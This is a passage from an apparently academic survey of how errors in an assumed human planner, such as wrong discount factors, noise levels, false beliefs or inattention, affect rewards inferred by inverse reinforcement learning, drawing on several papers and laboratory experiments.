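A program with the wrong planner can predict correctly for a long time, as with the man who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. Steinhardt and Evans give further examples from everyday computer use. If someone keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, a program whose planner assumes perfect memory might infer that this person wants to reset them. A student reads course notes online most days but takes the exam and starts an internship offline, so the online record includes the work but not its purpose. A program that wrongly assumes someone could take a certain action may also infer that she strongly prefers not to.

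Researchers can reduce mistakes in the assumed bias, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that they will never eliminate them, except possibly in very narrow domains. It therefore matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the assumed planner becomes less accurate. Researchers can tolerate the remaining errors if a mostly accurate planner leads to a mostly accurate reward, but the problem may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error can ruin the inference.

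### How a tiny difference in behaviour can mislead

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied programs that choose the reward under which the observed actions are most likely. They describe the reward by one or more numbers θ, and measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. For the error in the planner they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a state s is

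KL = Σ π*(a | s) log( π*(a | s) / π̃(a | s) )

Here π* is what the person does with a given reward, and π̃ is what the assumed planner would do with the same reward. The divergence is zero when the two agree, and it grows when the person often does things the assumed planner would rarely do.

Their first theorem applies to tasks in which actions vary continuously. For any assumed planner and any finite set of observations, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed behaviour, in every state and for every reward, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong.

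Hong and colleagues illustrate this with a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1, such as the setting of a dial, and gets the reward

r(a) = a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

A person likes low settings when the parameter θ is near 0 and high settings when it is near 1. The program inferring θ from her choices assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. This is true unless θ is below 0.001, in which case she is a billion times more likely than the program assumes to pick a setting in a tiny band, for example around 0.99. Even then, if the band is a trillionth wide, she picks a setting from it only about once in 1,700 tries. But if the program is given only one choice, and that choice is in the band, it will infer that she loves high settings when she really loves low ones.

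The theorem requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one. On a continuous dial, this only means that the probability is most concentrated there. She is still very unlikely to choose a setting from the band, so data like these would rarely occur, even though they meet the requirement. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial, because it places the bias exactly where the observations happen to be.

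### When a better planner guarantees a better reward

Their second theorem gives a condition that rules such cases out:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average KL

The average on the right is over the states the person visits and uses only her true reward. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the fit to the data to get worse at a minimum rate as θ moves away from its best value.

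With unlimited data, the true reward combined with the wrong planner fits the behaviour worse than a perfect model would, by an amount equal to the KL divergence. The inferred reward fits at least as well as the true reward but no better than a perfect model, so the two rewards differ in fit by at most the KL divergence. Because of log-concavity, a reward at distance x from the best-fitting reward fits worse by at least cx²/2. The squared distance between the true and inferred rewards is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

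For example, under this condition, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla would never switch to vanilla because chocolate became more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that the condition fails even in a simple grid of nine squares, where going up from the middle square is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also worked out limits on the divergence for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is γ* and the program assumes γ̃, then

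average KL ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.979, the limit on the error is about 71, which is too high to guarantee a small error. Under the formula, the error must fall to zero as the planner improves, but only experiments can show whether it is small in practice.

Hong and colleagues ran such experiments in three grid worlds of 8 by 4 squares. An agent could try to reach a goal worth 3 or stop at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of its moves went astray. The program had to infer the goal's value from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some agents underestimated how often moves go astray and others discounted the future too heavily, but the program allowed for neither bias. In all three grids, small divergences in behaviour led to small errors in the reward, and the errors grew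 less than proportionally to the divergences.

The pattern was the same in Lunar Lander, the game Reddy and colleagues used, where the program had to infer the landing pad's position. The simulated pilots either misjudged the power of their sideways thrust or had not finished learning to fly.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version with simpler controls and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players did not allow enough for gravity, and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers used the network in place of a human pilot and gave the program an assumed planner that copied the network with probability α and otherwise flew almost optimally. As α rose, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate, and small errors in the planner did not appear to cause large errors in the reward.

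This was an easy test, though. The program had only one number to infer, and the assumed planner contained the true planner, so raising α made the assumed planner more accurate in every situation. A researcher who adds a bias to a model of real people may correct one mistake while leaving others in place or making them worse.

### Which mistakes are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which mistakes about the planner do no damage, given unlimited data. Their first standard requires the inferred reward to lead to the same optimal policies as the true reward, and their second, stricter standard requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

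| Assumed planner | Mistakes that leave the optimal policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person's most likely action in each state is the best one | Only a wrong rationality coefficient |
| Optimal | None | None |

The Boltzmann model works for any pattern of random slips, provided that the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. Systematic biases tend to break this condition. For example, a gym member who usually stays at home breaks it if the best action is defined by undiscounted rewards.

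Neither planner is robust to a wrong discount factor or transition function. In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that getting these nearly right does not guarantee a nearly right ranking of policies, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022.

Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions with a metric called STARC. It removes the parts of each reward function that do not affect how it ranks policies, scales what remains to a standard size, and halves the distance between the results. Two reward functions that rank all policies identically have a distance of 0, and two that rank them in opposite orders have a distance of 1. An arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or the transition function can lead to a distance of about 0.5 between the true and inferred rewards, which they consider very large.

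A small error in the assumed discount factor can reverse the advice a person receives, as an invented example shows. Mira can take a reward immediately or wait one step for a reward of 100. Her discount factor is 0.95, so the later reward is worth 95 to her. The immediate reward is worth 95.5, and with β = 1 she takes it 62% of the time. A researcher knows β and the later reward but thinks her discount factor is 0.94. From her choices, he infers that the immediate reward is worth half a point more than 94, so he estimates it at 94.5. Anyone who combines this estimate with the correct discount factor will advise her to wait, even though she prefers the immediate reward. If the later reward were 10,000 and she still preferred the immediate one by half a point, an error of 0.0001 in the discount factor would be enough to reverse the advice.

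The table compares this with a different mistake, made about someone who chooses between a cup of tea and nothing.

| Mistake | True reward | Inferred reward | Squared error | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.94 instead of 0.95 | 95.5 | 94.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rationality coefficient of 2 instead of 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Hong and colleagues' measure rates the first mistake as minor and the second as worse. STARC, by contrast, gives the first mistake the highest possible distance, because with only two options a reversed preference reverses the whole ranking. It gives the second a distance of 0, because the tea drinker still prefers tea. But Mira would lose only half a point by waiting, and STARC doesn't reflect how little she cares because it scales every reward function to the same size.

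Near-indifference also explains another of Skalse and Abate's theorems. If one person chooses an option 50.1% of the time and another chooses it 49.9% of the time, they behave almost identically but have opposite preferences. So no planner whose behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann planner, can guarantee that the STARC distance stays small when the observed policy contains small errors. Both groups of researchers find that a tiny difference in behaviour can ruin the inference in the worst case, though Hong and colleagues' worst case requires a very peculiar person, while Skalse and Abate's requires only someone who is nearly indifferent between the options.

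Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' earlier paper for using squared distance, for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and for not establishing how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues had compared the rewards themselves because the harm from a wrong reward depends on where someone later uses it, and an unfavourable environment can magnify any small error. They acknowledged that more robust measures exist.

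The effect of assuming the wrong bias also depends heavily on what the researcher already knows about the reward. Skalse and Abate's proof about discount factors allows the true reward to be any function. They point out that if only one transition has a reward, a wrong discount factor may do no harm, because the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. Hong and colleagues' experiments, in which everything about the reward was known except one number, are much closer to that case than to the general one.

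### When mistakes are informative

Chan and colleagues found that a program that correctly models how an agent plans, including its bias, can learn more from some biased agents than from a perfectly rational one.

Suppose Tom passes a bakery every day. A pastry has a reward of 1, 2 or 3, and walking past has a reward of 0. If Tom never makes mistakes, he buys a pastry every day whatever its reward, so his behaviour shows only that the reward is positive. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, he walks past 27% of the time when the reward is 1, 12% when it is 2 and 5% when it is 3. His mistakes then reveal how much he likes pastries, because he walks past less often when the reward is higher. But a program that wrongly assumed β = 2 would infer from a rate of 12% that the reward is 1 instead of 2.

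Systematic errors can also help reveal an agent's rewards. In one of Chan and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can go for a reward of 4 or a smaller one that is easier to reach. A perfect planner always heads for the 4. A myopic planner that looks five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so its route shows which value is correct.

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random tasks, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated eight kinds of error at many strengths and gave the program the exact planner each time. After 30 observed steps, every kind of error except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which the program inferred the reward better than it did from a perfect planner. Moderate optimism helped most, but extreme strengths of an error often made the inference worse. Nobody has shown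 that real people's biases fall at the strengths that help.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a driver merging between two cars. The program had to work out which of four weights the driver gave to keeping to a target speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of rewards inferred by a second method |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.940 |
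| 7 | 25% | 0.350 |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way regardless of the weight, so the program did no better than a random guess among four options. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. The last column shows scores for a method that estimates all the weights in the reward function, where 1 means that their proportions are exactly right. This method started its search from the true weights, which is impossible in a real application.

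These advantages disappear when the program assumes the wrong planner. When Chan and colleagues had it assume a Boltzmann planner with β = 10 for agents that made other kinds of errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In the random tasks, this means it typically gave the true reward a probability below 1 in 64. The programs used exact planners, so the cause cannot be poor approximation by a neural network, which complicated Shah and colleagues' comparison.

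In the grid world, the myopic agent can choose a reward of 1 over a reward of 4. Leaving aside distance and slips, a Boltzmann planner with β = 10 would do this about once in ten trillion times. A program that assumes the agent is such a planner therefore infers from this choice that the smaller reward is worth nearly as much as the larger one, or more.

A roughly correct planner was often good enough. In many cases, a program that knew the kind of error but not its strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A program that mistook a short planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, also did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

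Chan and colleagues' results with wrong planners look much worse than Hong and colleagues', but the experiments differed. Hong and colleagues started from the correct planner and gradually increased the error. Chan and colleagues replaced one kind of planner with another and used a score, based on the probability given to the true reward, that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

### People who are still learning

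The planners above stay the same during the demonstrations, but real people improve with practice. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators who start without knowing what their actions will do and learn from the results.

In the simplest example, one button usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana. Someone who knows this and likes apples tends to press the apple button. The less reliable the buttons are, the less her choice matters to her and the less it reveals about which fruit she likes. If each button gives either fruit half the time, her choice reveals nothing. A beginner, who doesn't yet know what the buttons do, reveals nothing until her second press, when she tends to repeat her choice if she liked the fruit and switch if she didn't, however unreliable the buttons are.

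Learners can reveal differences in reward that experienced people cannot. Giles and Chan built a task with four possible reward functions that all make an experienced Boltzmann-rational demonstrator behave the same way. The program learned nothing about which reward was right from watching her for 500 episodes, but it became almost certain of the right one after watching a learner with β = 5 for as long.

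A beginner's expectations help explain this. If she expected no reward and both buttons give 5, she is pleased and tends to press the same one again. If both give −5, she tends to try the other. An experienced person would be indifferent between the buttons in either case. But the program can use the beginner's choices to distinguish the two cases only if it is given her initial expectations. In the simulations, it was given these, along with β and her learning rule.

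Programs inferred rewards poorly when they were wrong about whether the demonstrator was still learning. In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, each had a prior probability of 4%. After 181 episodes from a learner with β = 2, a program that assumed she was experienced gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. A program that treated an experienced demonstrator as a learner did about as badly.

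The details of how she learned mattered less. Giles and Chan used a family of learning rules with a setting λ, from 0 to 1, that controls how much she relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on her own estimate of what would follow. When her true λ was 0.5, programs that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%. Programs that ignored learning did worst on the earliest episodes, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

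The 2026 paper *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that a program can sometimes ignore learning and simply wait. It assumes that the learner chooses with Boltzmann noise and that her estimates of the rewards approach the truth. When the same choice comes up repeatedly, the program counts how often she has taken each action, n(a), and infers

R(a) − R(b) = (1/β) log( n(a) / n(b) )

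For example, suppose the true difference is 2 and β = 1. A learner who chooses at random 20 times and then behaves like an experienced person for 80 choices will take the better action about 80 times out of 100. For that record, the formula gives a difference of 1.4. If the learner makes 1,000 choices and only the first 20 are random, it gives 1.93.

The paper's guarantee applies only after the learner has tried every action, and it is weak for actions that she rarely takes. Trying every action may also take a long time, and in Giles and Chan's grid world 181 episodes were not enough.

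If we assume only that the learner's average regret approaches zero, even watching her for a long time reveals no more than her favourite action. A program meant only to act well on her behalf can still copy her most recent choice. The paper shows that, with rewards between 0 and 1, copying loses at most one point more in total than she loses through her own mistakes.

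## Laboratory experiments that measure bias on tasks with known goals

A researcher can remove one of the two unknowns in the equation p(R) = π by telling people what goal to pursue. She records their behaviour π and looks for the planner p that turns the known reward R into that behaviour. She then uses this planner to infer the reward in tasks where she does not know the goal. Shah and colleagues did this with simulated agents in their Algorithm 1.

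With people, the method rests on the assumptions that they pursue the goal the researcher sets and that they make the same errors when they pursue other goals.

### Learning what players believe about a game

Reddy and colleagues used known goals to find a player's internal dynamics model T̂, her possibly false belief about what her actions do. Their algorithm searches for a belief under which the buttons she pressed would have been good choices. It cannot learn her belief by watching what follows each action, as a program learning real physics can, because her belief affects which buttons she presses but not what happens after she presses them.

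It gives each training task its own action values Q, since each task has a different reward, but all tasks share one T̂. It then adjusts Q and T̂ together to minimise

cost = −Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²

δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The first term is small when the values Q make the player's recorded actions likely. The second is small when a planner with the belief T̂ and the known reward R would compute the same values, and ρ sets the weight of this term. V(s′) is a smoothed maximum of the action values in the next state. Without the second term, the algorithm could give a high value to whatever the player did and learn nothing about her beliefs.

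Even when the reward is known, many beliefs can explain the same play. For example, if a player has only one target, she might think that every button she pressed would take her straight there. This explanation is less likely to fit when there is a second target, because one belief has to account for both routes. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs to mix-ups between the buttons' real effects. A player could then think that "left" does what "down" really does, but not that it carries her across the map. In principle, the algorithm can also run with unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made the correct belief too difficult to learn.

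The first test used simulated players in a grid of 49 squares, any of which could be the target. The players confused the buttons, either in the same way everywhere or differently in different parts of the grid. The algorithm recovered the first kind of confusion much more easily, and more training targets improved its accuracy. In another test, the simulated player had to move a point to a target but believed that inertia did not exist, so it kept overshooting. The algorithm correctly learned that the player expected each key press to move the point directly and the point to stop when the key was released.

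In one simulation, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a player who was mistaken about what the buttons did, because it assumed that the player knew. It learned the rewards accurately once it used the belief that the algorithm had recovered. Estimating the belief and the rewards at the same time worked better than chance, but much worse than this two-stage approach.

### Helping people land a spacecraft

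Twelve people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, each serving as a task with a known reward. After a short practice they played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, some starting with help and some without. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random settings of the game's seven physical parameters, such as engine power, and used the algorithm to find which settings made the unassisted play look most sensible. The speed of the game mattered far more than the other parameters. People played as though the game ran more slowly than it did, which also made gravity seem weaker, and they often crashed.

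Each time a player pressed a button, the computer used this belief to predict where she expected the spacecraft to go, then fired whichever engine would actually come closest to taking it there. It did not need to know which site she was aiming for. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less, and both differences were highly significant. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

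Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the learned belief is accurate, since a player's real beliefs can't be observed directly. But a player who knows how fast the spacecraft falls and can't react in time would also play as though the game were slower. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Both changes would benefit someone with slow reactions. A condition in which the computer slowed the spacecraft without using the learned belief could have separated the two explanations, but the study did not include one. Reddy and colleagues also allow that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard.

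The distinction matters little inside the game, but it would matter if someone used the learned belief elsewhere. For example, a person whose only problem is slow reactions needs no correction when she plans a landing on paper.

The experiment also measured an error that players had in common. The computer helped each player using a belief learned from earlier players, and the researchers later got the same belief when they fitted one to that player's own play. This shows that the correction carried over from one person to another within the game, but not that the method can detect differences between people. Reddy and colleagues did not try to infer any human player's reward.

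### Measuring noise for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured something much simpler, the rationality coefficient β, separately for three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a route, comparing two finished routes, and stopping a robot partway along its route. The Boltzmann formula covers all three because each is a choice from a set of options, but people may be far more careful with one kind than with another. Researchers often ignore this and set β to 1 for every kind.

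The task was to cross a grid whose squares had four colours, with a reward for each colour. In the simulations, the program first received 20 pieces of feedback based on four known reward functions and used them to fit β. It then received five more, based on an unknown reward function, and used them to infer that function from 1,000 candidates. When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β was off by only about 0.05 on average, and the program did about as well as one given the true β.

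Assuming too high a β did much more damage than assuming too low a β. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by an amount x, then

P(her choice | true reward) ≤ exp(−βx)

With x = 2, a program that assumes β = 1 gives this choice a probability of at most 14% under the true reward. A program that assumes β = 5 gives it a probability of at most 1 in 22,000, so one such mistake almost rules out the true reward. A program with a low β still treats many rewards as plausible and acts on their average. In the simulations, this added little regret, although the inferred values were further from the true ones.

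Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that if a person never errs, her true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the program assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the result can fail once it is included. For example, if two routes are truly worth 0.8 and 0.6, a reward function that makes them worth 1 and 0 fits her choice of the first route better at every positive β. The advice to guess low therefore rests on the simulations and on the formula above.

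### Why fitting noise helps with systematic bias

More surprisingly, fitting β could help even when the errors were systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who discounted the future too heavily, people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, and people who were too optimistic or pessimistic. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for the first two biases but not for the third. For people with both of the first two biases, the program with β = 1 had an average regret of 0.37, on a scale where behaving randomly scores 1. Fitting β reduced this to 0.11, and using an exact model of the biases reduced it to 0.05.

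In an invented example, Dana gives any delayed reward half its proper weight and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. In the calibration tasks, she chooses many times between 2 points now and 3 later, and equally often between 2 points now and 8 later. She waits 38% of the time for the 3 and 88% of the time for the 8. A Boltzmann model without this discounting fits her choices best with β at about 0.29.

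Next Dana turns down a delayed reward of unknown size and takes 2 points immediately. If the delayed reward is 8, the true probability of this choice is 12%. The calibrated program puts it at 15%, while a program with β = 1 puts it at 0.2% and so nearly rules out a reward of 8. With the fitted β, the program draws conclusions about as strong as Dana's behaviour warrants. But fitting β does not identify her bias, so the program still predicts that she will wait for 3 points more often than not.

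Estimating β from calibration tasks with known goals fails if the best-fitting β differs from one reward function to the next, because the estimate is then wrong for the new one. This happened with optimism, and when the optimism was very strong, no reward function combined with Boltzmann noise closely matched the behaviour. With extreme short-sightedness, a single β described the behaviour well for every reward function, but so many reward functions fitted equally well that the program could not identify the right one.

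A program that knows β can also choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the most informative when people were highly rational, but comparisons were better when people were noisy, even if β was the same for both kinds of feedback. Someone giving a demonstration can make many moves, most of which reveal little about the reward, and a noisy person often makes one of those. A comparison can limit her to two options that distinguish the likely rewards. Comparisons also avoid some biases. A player who misjudges what the controls do will give poor demonstrations, but she can still see which of two finished routes is better.

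Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which appeared on the screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and having the player's marker keep sliding in its last direction unless she pressed a key. For each reward function, they fitted β on the other four and then tried to infer the one left out.

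Fitting β gave significantly better results than β = 1 for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the program could choose which kind of feedback to use (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people got almost entirely right. The published error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, although five trials from one person are not. If the significance tests did the same, the p-values are too low.

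### Drivers who overlook things

A bias can also lie in what a person notices. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans perfectly but only for the objects she attends to. Before setting off, she selects a set C of objects with probability

P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − |C| + Σ λₖ nₖ(C) )

V(C) is the reward she will actually collect if she plans as though only the objects in C existed. |C|, the number of objects in the set, represents mental effort. nₖ(C) is the number of objects of kind k, such as ice patches, in the set, and λₖ is her bias towards noticing that kind. If λₖ is negative, she tends to overlook them.

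The researchers treated the reward as known and searched for the biases that made the observed routes most likely. Drivers in a simple grid earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. The car had a 40% chance of slipping sideways on ice. The program used 125 drives from each of 1,000 simulated drivers. It recovered the biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate about parked cars.

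The formula shows why. Suppose a driver will hit a cone unless she notices it. Noticing it saves 10 points, minus 1 for the effort, for a net gain of 9. Adding a bias of −10 brings the total to −1, so she notices the cone only 27% of the time. For a parked car the net gain is at least 99, so even a driver with a bias of −50, the strongest in the test, practically always notices it. Where parked cars are in the way, she therefore drives like someone with a bias of +50. A bias is easiest to infer from behaviour when overlooking something changes the route but isn't disastrous.

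Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain inattentive driving without a model of attention, since a driver who overlooks ice might appear to enjoy driving on it. They simulated 100 drives by a driver with a moderate tendency to overlook ice. They then gave an IRL program the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and fit the driver's noise and discount factor.

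Its best explanation still missed important features of the behaviour. The original driver crossed two ice patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted driver crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted driver was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This is probably because a driver who overlooks ice expects to go straight, whereas one who enjoys ice still knows that she may slide into a cone and plans for that.

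This proves that such failures exist, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers looked for a suitable layout and generated the drives from their own model. A reward that could vary freely with every position and action would have fitted better, but it would have been little more than a list of the driver's moves, like the greedy explanation of Nora's evenings.

In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recordings from real roads. They simulated 215 drivers with different biases about the direction and movement of other vehicles, and recovered each driver's biases from 80 short drives totaling about 12 minutes. The surrounding traffic followed the recordings of human driving, but the drivers whose biases were estimated were all simulated, so how well the method works on people remains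 unknown.

### Choices between gambles with stated payoffs

The largest experiment with known payoffs involves no planning over time. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected people's choices within 9,831 pairs of gambles, while the largest earlier collection had fewer than 300 pairs. People could read every possible payoff and its probability for each gamble, so the researchers knew the stakes of every choice and could focus on the rule people used to choose.

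They trained neural networks to predict how often people chose each gamble, and restricted the networks to match particular theories. In one version, a gamble with payoffs xᵢ and probabilities pᵢ attracts people in proportion to

exp( η Σ u(xᵢ) w(pᵢ) )

This is the Boltzmann formula with η in place of β. The network learns a curve u for how people value amounts of money and a curve w for how they weight probabilities. If w(pᵢ) = pᵢ, the formula becomes expected utility theory, the standard economic account. If w is free to vary, it becomes a form of Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory.

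The table shows how often each learned rule predicted the option that most people chose, in pairs of gambles that it had not seen.

| Learned rule | What it can represent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | One curve for payoffs | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | One curve for payoffs and one for probabilities | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, blended according to the pair of gambles | 84.2% |
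| Unrestricted network | Any rule that uses both gambles | 84.8% |

The learned curves looked much like those that economists and psychologists had proposed by hand. Each extra dollar counted for less, and people reacted differently to gains and losses. But in the best rules, the appeal of a gamble also depended on the alternative. A rule that assigns each gamble a fixed value cannot fully describe such choices, so a program that infers preferences from them has to consider the rejected option when estimating how the person valued the chosen one.

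The unrestricted network predicts well but is hard to interpret, so Peterson and colleagues built the mixture to keep most of the network's predictive advantage in a form people can understand. One of the mixture's payoff curves gives losses more weight than gains, and one of its probability curves exaggerates small probabilities. The mixture uses these curves more in some problems than in others, depending on features such as the best and worst outcomes.

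With about as much data as earlier experiments had, a popular later version of prospect theory outperformed the original, but with more data the original did better. A researcher who chooses a model of human error based on a few hundred problems may therefore choose the wrong one.

The learned rules take dollars as input, and a dollar is not a unit of reward. As with the refused coin toss, we cannot tell from predictions of choices whether the curve u describes what people want or a mistake they make.

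### Further work on the gamble data

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced choices13k, a public collection of human choices between gambles, and showed that a neural network needs less human data if it is first trained on synthetic data generated from a psychological model.

Individuals differ more than a single rule for everyone suggests. *To each their own theory* (2023) compared many theories person by person and found that almost every theory fitted some group of people best. The mixture of theories explained the most, but prospect theory and regret theory also did well. Peterson and colleagues had adjusted their mixture to individual participants. Its average squared error in predicting those participants' choices was 0.058, slightly lower than the 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory.

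*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained language models to reason in words about the choices in choices13k. The biases they named included optimism (37 problems) and a tendency to treat all outcomes as equally likely (41 problems). The models also named delay discounting and social norms for some problems, although each choice is between two gambles and involves neither delays nor other people. A named bias can therefore help a model predict a choice even if it didn't cause the choice.

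### Whether people adopt the goal they are given

All these methods attribute any gap between the stated goal and people's behaviour to the planner. If people are also pursuing another goal, the methods will wrongly count its effects as planning errors.

The evidence that people adopted the goals is weak. In Lunar Lander, players without help gave an average rating of 6.42 out of 7 to the statement that they understood how to complete the task, but they could have understood the goal without caring about it. Reddy and colleagues' reward function also penalised speed, tilt and moving away from the landing site, and players who knew the rules may have weighed these penalties differently.

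Ghosal and colleagues paid their seven participants a total of $105, the guaranteed minimum of $15 each, so nobody earned more by scoring more points. They acknowledge that their method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. They cite a driving-simulator study in which this kind of calibration worked well, but expect it to be difficult in other settings.

Peterson and colleagues gave people a better reason to try by picking one gamble at random at the end and paying each participant according to their choice in it, so any choice could affect the payment. Some pairs of gambles also serve as a check, because every outcome of one is better than every outcome of the other, and anyone who wants money should take the better one. People did not always do so, and the mixture of theories needs a separate fixed probability for these mistakes. These mistakes presumably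 come from misreading or inattention, since no ordinary attitude to risk would explain them.

The effect of an extra motive depends on whether people have it in other tasks too. If a participant dislikes pressing keys, the program learns a planner that avoids effort. If she dislikes effort just as much in the next task, the program can correctly infer what else she wants there. But if she avoided effort only because the experiment bored her, the program will wrongly predict that she avoids effort at home too, and when she works hard for something there, it will overestimate how much she wants it.

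A participant's indifference to points does less harm if the program measures only β. If she cares less about points than the researcher supposes, the program will measure too low a β and underestimate how carefully she chooses when something matters to her. According to Ghosal and colleagues, underestimating β is less harmful than overestimating it. There is no similar safeguard when the program measures a false belief about physics, because a bored player might lead it to correct for a belief she does not hold.

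### Whether a measured bias carries over

In the experiments with people described here, only Ghosal and colleagues inferred a reward, and they had assigned that reward themselves. They measured β on some colour schemes and applied it to another in the same grid, within one session and with the same controls. They also kept all the colour rewards on the same overall scale. But a β measured in points cannot be applied directly to someone's wish to see her family or finish a degree, because those wishes are not measured in points.

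Their results also give a reason to doubt that a person has a single β. The same seven people made almost perfect comparisons but much poorer demonstrations, even though their goals were the same in both. Other biases also change with circumstances. Kim and colleagues, who modelled how far ahead pedestrians and drivers look, cite experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped considering a course of action when it began with a large loss.

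Psychologists have tested whether laboratory measures stay stable over time, mostly for traits related to self-control. Enkavi (2017) reported on a project in which 150 people completed 37 tasks and 23 questionnaires twice, an average of 115 days apart. They belonged to a group of 522 people who had taken the tests online, as *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* explains. The usual measure of stability in such studies is the intraclass correlation:

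ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

It is 1 if everyone keeps the same score and 0 if the differences between people are entirely temporary.

Kim and colleagues, citing the 2019 paper by Enkavi and colleagues and two later ones, report that model parameters from laboratory tasks often have limited stability between sessions. These parameters also often correlate only weakly with what people report about themselves. *The measurement of self-regulation in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study* describes questionnaires as typically reliable and behavioural tasks as often unreliable. *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data* cites earlier work by the same researchers, in which questionnaires about self-control predicted real-life outcomes better than tasks did. These findings raise doubts about measuring bias by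 watching people perform tasks.

Low stability is a much bigger problem for measuring individuals than for measuring a group. Suppose people's true values of β have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The ICC is only 0.1. If someone scores 1.6, the best estimate of her true β is 1.06, so the test reveals very little about her. But the average score of 100 people would typically be within about 0.03 of the true average. The shared belief that Reddy and colleagues found in Lunar Lander could therefore be real and useful even if nobody could reliably rank the players by how strongly they held it.

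The self-control tests do not directly measure beliefs about physics or attention to ice, which may be more stable. Tasks that resemble real life may give more useful measurements. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which performance in a driving game correlated more strongly with people's own reports of impulsivity than traditional laboratory measures did. But the more realistic a task is, the harder it is to specify the reward for every situation, and the researcher can no longer treat the goal as known.

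## Experiments that fit attitudes to risk together with the reward

Outside the laboratory, a researcher usually has to infer both what someone wants and how they treat risk from the same choices. The two are easy to confuse. A driver who stays far behind the car ahead may overestimate the chance of a crash, or may mind crashing more than other people do.

### Three explanations for a refused gamble

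Suppose Lena can choose between €50 for certain and a 50% chance of €110. The gamble is worth €55 on average, but she takes the €50. At least three explanations fit her choice.

Each extra euro may matter less to her than the last. If a sum x gives her a reward of √x, the €50 is worth 7.1 and the gamble 5.2. Or her reward may be proportional to the money, but she gives the even chance a weight of 0.42, which makes the gamble worth €46. Or she may dislike gambling. If the suspense is as bad for her as losing €10, the gamble is worth €45.

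Offering her the same choice again would not help, but two other offers would.

| Offer | Square-root utility | Weight of 0.42 | Dislike of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
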